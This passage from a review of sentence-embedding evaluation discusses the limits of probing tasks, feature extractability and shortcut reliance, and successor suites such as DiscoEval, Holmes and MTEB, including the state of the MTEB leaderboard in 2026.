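The downstream tasks are even worse at separating robust from brittle training. Mahajan and colleagues, whose five encoders all failed their antonym test, also swapped up to three pairs of words in a sentence. They argued that a good encoder should place a paraphrase closer to the original than a jumbled copy. None of the five did so reliably, including Sentence-BERT and InferSent, which averaged 86.9 and 85.6 on seven SentEval downstream tasks.

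This result confirms that high downstream scores are not evidence of sensitivity to word order, as expected given that a bag of vectors does well on the same tasks. It is weaker evidence that the encoders have lost word order, because a jumbled copy shares every word with the original and a paraphrase does not. If cosine similarity increases with word overlap, the copy will score higher than the paraphrase whatever else the embeddings contain.

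Their synonym test has a similar flaw. An encoder passed if replacing words with synonyms left the cosine high, so the test favors encoders that give high cosines to almost everything. LASER does this. Its cosine for unrelated Wikipedia sentences averaged 0.61, compared with 0.01 for Sentence-BERT. LASER came out best on the synonym test, although it averaged only 72.0 on SentEval.

### From extracting a feature to relying on it

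A fine-tuned model can be misled by lexical overlap even when a probe can find much better information in its vectors. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides against the alternative.

In HANS, the target feature is what the structure of the sentences implies, and the spurious feature is word overlap. The two may agree in most training pairs. Only pairs with high overlap and no entailment provide evidence that overlap is not enough. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability by description length and found that a model needs fewer of these pairs when the target feature is easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

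*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to reinforcement learning. It divides the description length of the spurious feature by that of the target feature, so a ratio below 1 means the spurious feature is easier to extract. Across four tasks with GPT-2, the ratio ranged from 0.29 to 3.42. *MultiContrievers* (2024) also cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender predicts gender bias in tasks such as classifying biographies.

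This is a much better use of probes than ranking encoders by accuracy, because it compares two features that a model could use to make the same prediction. SentEval's tasks could supply some of the features, but its scores are accuracies, and it has no probe for overlap between two sentences.

The timing of the measurement matters too. Lovering and colleagues measured extractability before fine-tuning. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured it afterwards, in models trained to avoid shortcuts such as lexical overlap, and found that the shortcuts had become easier to extract. The models that rely least on overlap might therefore score highest on a probe for it.

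Extractability before fine-tuning may help explain why McCoy and colleagues' models averaged only 28% on the overlap pairs, but it cannot explain the spread among them. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT, so each feature was equally easy to extract in every model, yet their scores ranged from 5% to 55%.

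## The suites that followed

SentEval tests only frozen embeddings, so it can't evaluate a complete fine-tuned model, such as one of McCoy and colleagues' BERTs. For several years, researchers mostly compared such models on GLUE, a collection of English tasks that appeared in 2018, the same year as SentEval. Later suites kept the encoder frozen but added longer texts, more languages, more linguistic phenomena, or uses such as search.

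### Scoring the whole system

GLUE shares some of its data with SentEval, including MRPC, SST-2 and the STS Benchmark, but GLUE lets developers change every parameter of the model. Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Benchmarks for Spanish Sentence Representations*, describe GLUE as a test of how well a model adapts to a task, and SentEval as a test of how well its vectors work as input to a classifier.

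Frozen scores are a poor guide for a developer who wants the best result on one task, because systems trained directly on a task usually beat the frozen encoders of 2018. Allowing fine-tuning addressed this weakness and also let models process two sentences together, without first compressing each into a vector.

A GLUE score measures a whole system's performance, and that system may not produce a sentence embedding. For example, fine-tuning BERT on film reviews makes word order harder to recover from its vectors, but the GLUE score for film reviews doesn't reflect this. After BERT's release in late 2018, many researchers lost interest in comparing frozen embeddings.

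*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) gives GLUE too much credit for establishing evaluation on many tasks as the new paradigm, since Kiros and colleagues had tested SkipThought on eight tasks three years before GLUE. The survey is more convincing when it praises GLUE's diagnostic set, which exposed models that relied on word overlap and other accidental cues. SentEval's downstream tasks included no comparable diagnostic.

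### More than one sentence

No SentEval task asks how a sentence fits into a longer text. Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019), in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*, introduced DiscoEval to fill this gap. It follows SentEval's procedure, with frozen encoders and mostly logistic regression, and has seven groups of tasks:

| Task | What the classifier must decide | SkipThought | InferSent | BERT-Large |
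|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | where the first of five sentences really belongs | 47.5 | 45.8 | 53.8 |
| Ordering | whether two sentences are in the right order | 64.6 | 62.9 | 69.3 |
| Coherence | whether one of six sentences comes from another text | 55.2 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| Section | whether a sentence comes from a paper's abstract | 77.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Explicit relations | how two sentences relate, with a connective such as "but" removed | 39.3 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
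| Implicit relations | the same, where the writer used no connective | 40.2 | 38.8 | 43.6 |
| Discourse tree | how two stretches of an article relate | 59.7 | 52.3 | 59.1 |
| Average | | 54.8 | 50.8 | 58.6 |

InferSent beats SkipThought on all four groups of SentEval tasks in the paper but trails it by 4 points here. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SkipThought's training, which involved predicting neighbouring sentences. That may be part of the reason, but more than half the gap comes from the section task, which uses only one sentence at a time and probably tests style more than relations between sentences.

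The classifier limits some of the other tasks too. For ordering, it receives the two embeddings and their difference. A logistic regression then computes

w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·(x₁ − x₂) = (w₁ + w₃)·x₁ + (w₂ − w₃)·x₂,

which gives each sentence a separate score and adds the two. It can learn that a sentence starting with "These functions" rarely comes first, but it can't check whether the other sentence mentions any functions. The position task has the same limitation. When Chen and colleagues removed the four surrounding sentences from it, the accuracy of their baseline encoder fell only from 47.3% to 43.2%, with guessing at 20%.

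For the coherence task, they noticed the problem and added a hidden layer of 2,000 units, which raised the baseline from 52.0% to 61.0%. They left the hidden layer out of the other tasks because more complex classifiers gave noisier comparisons. The two relation tasks don't need one, because their features include the product and absolute difference of the embeddings, which do let a linear classifier compare two sentences.

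An English speaker who tried 50 examples from each source averaged 84.7% on position and 77.3% on ordering, well above BERT-Large. (The paper's summary has these two averages the wrong way round, judging by its figures for each source.)

DiscoEval tests how well encoders capture discourse, which SentEval had left out, though its simplest tasks do so only indirectly. *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models* (2020) used DiscoEval with frozen weights and reported new best results on four tasks. *Disco-Bench* (2023) criticized DiscoEval for covering only English and only sentence encoders, and introduced discourse tasks in Chinese and English that can also be used to test text-generating models.

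### More languages

In *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (2019), Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal used Wikipedia text to rebuild nine of the ten probing tasks in English, French, German, Spanish and Russian. They dropped TopConst because encyclopedia sentences vary too little in structure.

The new English data helped address one worry about the original tasks, that their sentences come from self-published novels. Six encoders trained on entailment gave similar results on the novels and on Wikipedia, with small differences on WC and TreeDepth. All six scored between 49% and 51% on the Wikipedia version of SOMO. One was a max-pooled BiLSTM much like the one that scored 62.1% after entailment training in 2018, which is another reason to doubt the older SOMO scores.

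X-Probe examined what information in an English encoder's embeddings is preserved when encoders for other languages are trained to imitate it. For each language, Ravishankar and colleagues trained an encoder to bring its embedding of a translated sentence close to the English encoder's embedding of the original. They did not test whether conclusions from English hold in other languages.

Some scores were higher in the other four languages than in English. On sentence length, the max-pooled BiLSTM scored 51% in English and between 61% and 68% in the others. Ravishankar and colleagues could not explain how an encoder trained to copy the English one could outscore it. Each language has its own test sentences, so some of the difference may come from the data. Russian did worse than the other languages on most tasks, perhaps because its word vectors matched the English ones less well.

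Araujo and colleagues came closer to testing whether conclusions drawn from English hold in Spanish, because they used encoders trained directly on Spanish. Their Spanish SentEval combines X-Probe's nine tasks with tasks on film reviews, question types, entailment, paraphrase and similarity. They also built a Spanish DiscoEval and compared seven encoders on both suites.

They found the results broadly similar to those in English. In both languages, transformers clearly trailed some other models on similarity but did better on discourse. In Spanish, Sent2Vec, a simple model built from vectors for words and short phrases, led on similarity with a correlation of 76.1, while a Spanish RoBERTa reached only 41.3. In Chen and colleagues' English results, InferSent scored 63.4 on the untrained similarity tasks and BERT-Base scored 30.1. The Spanish results are more encouraging than those of Eger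 and colleagues, whose English scores carried over poorly to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, but Spanish is also much closer to English than those languages are.

Multilingual BERT came first in five of the nine task groups, including probing. Araujo and colleagues took this as evidence that training on several languages gives richer embeddings. The evidence is weak, since the models also differ in their training data, and BETO, a Spanish BERT, beat multilingual BERT by 5.9 points on single-sentence classification.

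The Spanish suite fixed one weakness of the original. Its paraphrase pairs share most of their words, so a bag of vectors should do much worse on them than on MRPC. But as in the original, the entailment classifier can't distinguish which sentence is supposed to entail the other.

### More phenomena

By 2023 there were many probing studies, but they were hard to compare. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 of them, covering 289 tasks and 161 language models. Only three of the models had results on more than a fifth of the tasks. Conneau and Kiela had made much the same complaint about downstream tasks.

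Holmes, published in 2024, combines 208 English datasets, including SentEval's Tense task, to cover 66 phenomena in morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Waldis and colleagues used it to test 59 models. They trained linear probes on the final layer's vector for a word, or on the average of its vectors over a phrase or sentence.

They also added the controls that SentEval lacks. They trained each probe with five seeds, and the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.07 in another study that reworded the prompts given to language models. They measured description length as a compression ratio, the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with one. In the earlier example with 800 labels, encoder A's ratio would be 800/454 = 1.8 and encoder B's would be 1.2. The average ratio in their tests was 1.9. Selectivity, which they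 tested only on the smaller models, averaged 0.31.

The selectivity check is weaker than it sounds, because for whole sentences selectivity is little more than the score minus chance. The published figures for the easier two-class datasets fit this, with scores of about 0.6 to 0.9 and selectivity of about 0.2 to 0.5, 0.4 lower at both ends. Waldis and colleagues cite the correlation between scores and selectivity as strong evidence that the scores are reliable, but on such datasets the correlation is nearly guaranteed.

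They compare models mainly by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. They drew three findings from it.

- **Architecture:** Among models with up to 220 million parameters, those that use context on both sides of a word, like BERT, won 52% of comparisons. Those that process text from left to right won 21%. Even a left-to-right model with 70 billion parameters did not match BERT at tagging the most common words.
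- **Size:** Larger models did better. In the Pythia family, morphology and syntax improved sharply above half a billion parameters, and in the T5 family above one billion.
- **Instruction tuning:** Training models to follow instructions raised the win rate by 10% on morphology and 5% on syntax, but lowered it by 3% on semantics. Overall, six of the eleven tuned models improved and five got worse, so there is no dependable general effect.

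The finding on architecture may partly reflect the choice of layer, a limitation Waldis and colleagues acknowledge. The last layer of a left-to-right model is closest to predicting the next word. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 ranked ninth of eleven entries on a set of classification tasks when the probe used the final layer, and third when it used vectors from a fixed point inside the model.

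Running all of Holmes on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about six GPU days for the vectors and two more days for the probes. A reduced version, FlashHolmes, needs about 3% of the computation and usually ranks a model within one or two places of its rank in the full version. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) used it to compare small and compressed language models.

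Many newer tests of linguistic knowledge question the model directly instead of probing its vectors. In *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026) turned an atlas of 2,660 languages into multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o, by then an old model, did best with 36.7% correct, no better than always giving the most common answer. Such tests don't replace probes, because a model may represent a grammatical distinction without being able to answer questions about it. When Waldis and colleagues ranked models on the same grammar data by probing and by prompting, the two rankings correlated at only 0.05.

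### More uses

In 2022, most new sentence encoders were still published with scores for only similarity and classification. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) objected in *MTEB* that such scores don't show whether an encoder works well for search or clustering. SentEval has no tasks of either kind. Their Massive Text Embedding Benchmark has 58 datasets covering eight types of task, including search and clustering.

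In a retrieval task, the program embeds a query and a collection of documents and ranks the documents by cosine similarity. The score, nDCG@10, rewards relevant documents near the top. If there is only one, at rank r, the score is

1 / log₂(r + 1),

or 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 below tenth place. Papers multiply it by 100. For clustering, an algorithm groups the embeddings without using any labels, and the score measures how well the groups match the real topics.

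These are some of the first results, averaged over the English datasets of each type:

| | Classification | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 57.3 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 21.6 |
| Averaged BERT vectors | 61.7 | 54.4 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 67.3 | 79.1 | 33.4 | 21.8 |
| MPNet | 65.1 | 80.3 | 43.7 | 43.8 |

SimCSE leads averaged GloVe vectors by 17 points on similarity but by only 0.2 on retrieval. MPNet, an encoder fine-tuned on much more varied data, is only about a point better than SimCSE on similarity but scores twice as high on retrieval. Someone choosing an encoder for a search engine by SentEval scores could easily have picked the wrong one. Of the changes in this section, adding retrieval tests addressed the most serious practical weakness.

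*MMTEB*, the 2025 extension, covers more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. To reduce overlap between datasets, its developers predicted each task's scores from the other tasks, removed the most predictable task, and repeated this until no task was too predictable. This cut the English benchmark from 56 tasks to 41. With smaller document collections as well, the time needed to test a seven-billion-parameter model fell from as much as two days to about three hours, though the faster test also used a newer processor.

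This English version keeps mainly SentEval's similarity data. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* lists STS 2012 to 2015, the STS Benchmark and SICK-R among the English tasks. The eight classification datasets it lists include bank customers' questions, toxic comments and IMDb film reviews, but none of SentEval's. The ten probing tasks are also missing, and MTEB tests what embeddings are useful for without testing what they contain.

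### The leaderboard in 2026

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls MTEB the "de facto reference leaderboard" for embedding models, and developers use their MTEB scores to advertise their models. Jina AI, for example, released *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* in February 2026 with scores of 71.7 on the English version and 67.7 on the multilingual one, which the company called the best for a multilingual model with under a billion parameters. In July, *Bekko Embedding* (2026) named Nemotron-3-Embed-8B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and pplx-embed-v1-4b among the stronger models for people with enough computing power. All three are built on large language models.

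General-purpose language models now compete with embedding models. In August 2026, *The Embedder's Dilemma* ranked 36 models of both kinds on MTEB-style tasks. Google's Gemini Pro scored 77.6 and the best embedding model, Octen-8B, scored 77.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language models were better at retrieval, and the embedding models were better at classification.

As with SentEval, papers report results under the same name but run different sets of tasks. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (2026) reports only eight English retrieval tasks because the full multilingual collection takes days of GPU time, and many other papers do the same. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* uses 37 of the 41 English tasks.

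MTEB has two official averages for the same set of tasks. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) explains that one weights every task equally and the other weights every task type equally. In the original MTEB results, the large search model SGPT-5.8B leads MPNet by 58.8 to 57.8 on the first average. On the second, newly calculated from the same table, MPNet leads by 57.5 to 57.2 because the single summarization dataset counts as much as all 15 retrieval datasets together. The multilingual leaderboard avoids this choice by using the Borda count, which also has problems.

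Developers can also train on the benchmark's own datasets. To make the benchmark a test on unfamiliar tasks, the maintainers left MS MARCO and Natural Questions, two search datasets often used for fine-tuning, out of the 2025 English version. This helps only as long as developers don't train on the remaining datasets, which are all public. RTEB, a newer retrieval benchmark in the MTEB framework, covers law, finance, health care and code. It has both open datasets, which outside researchers can run themselves, and private ones. Private datasets are a much stronger safeguard because developers can't obtain them, but outsiders can't check the scores.

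The maintainers tried to make results reproducible by versioning the datasets and software and publishing the result files. Version numbers don't specify which instruction a model should get with each text, though that choice can change the model's rank.

### Who still uses SentEval

In 2025, Sancheti and colleagues, some of them at the Meta laboratory that released SentEval, used only its probing tasks. They left the downstream tasks to MTEB, which they said already includes them. MTEB does include most of SentEval's similarity data, but not datasets such as MR, CR and TREC.

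Researchers now commonly use SentEval to find out what sentence vectors contain, as Cheng and colleagues and Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher did in their 2026 studies. Some researchers who extract sentence embeddings from large language models still use its downstream tasks, mainly because earlier papers reported results on them.
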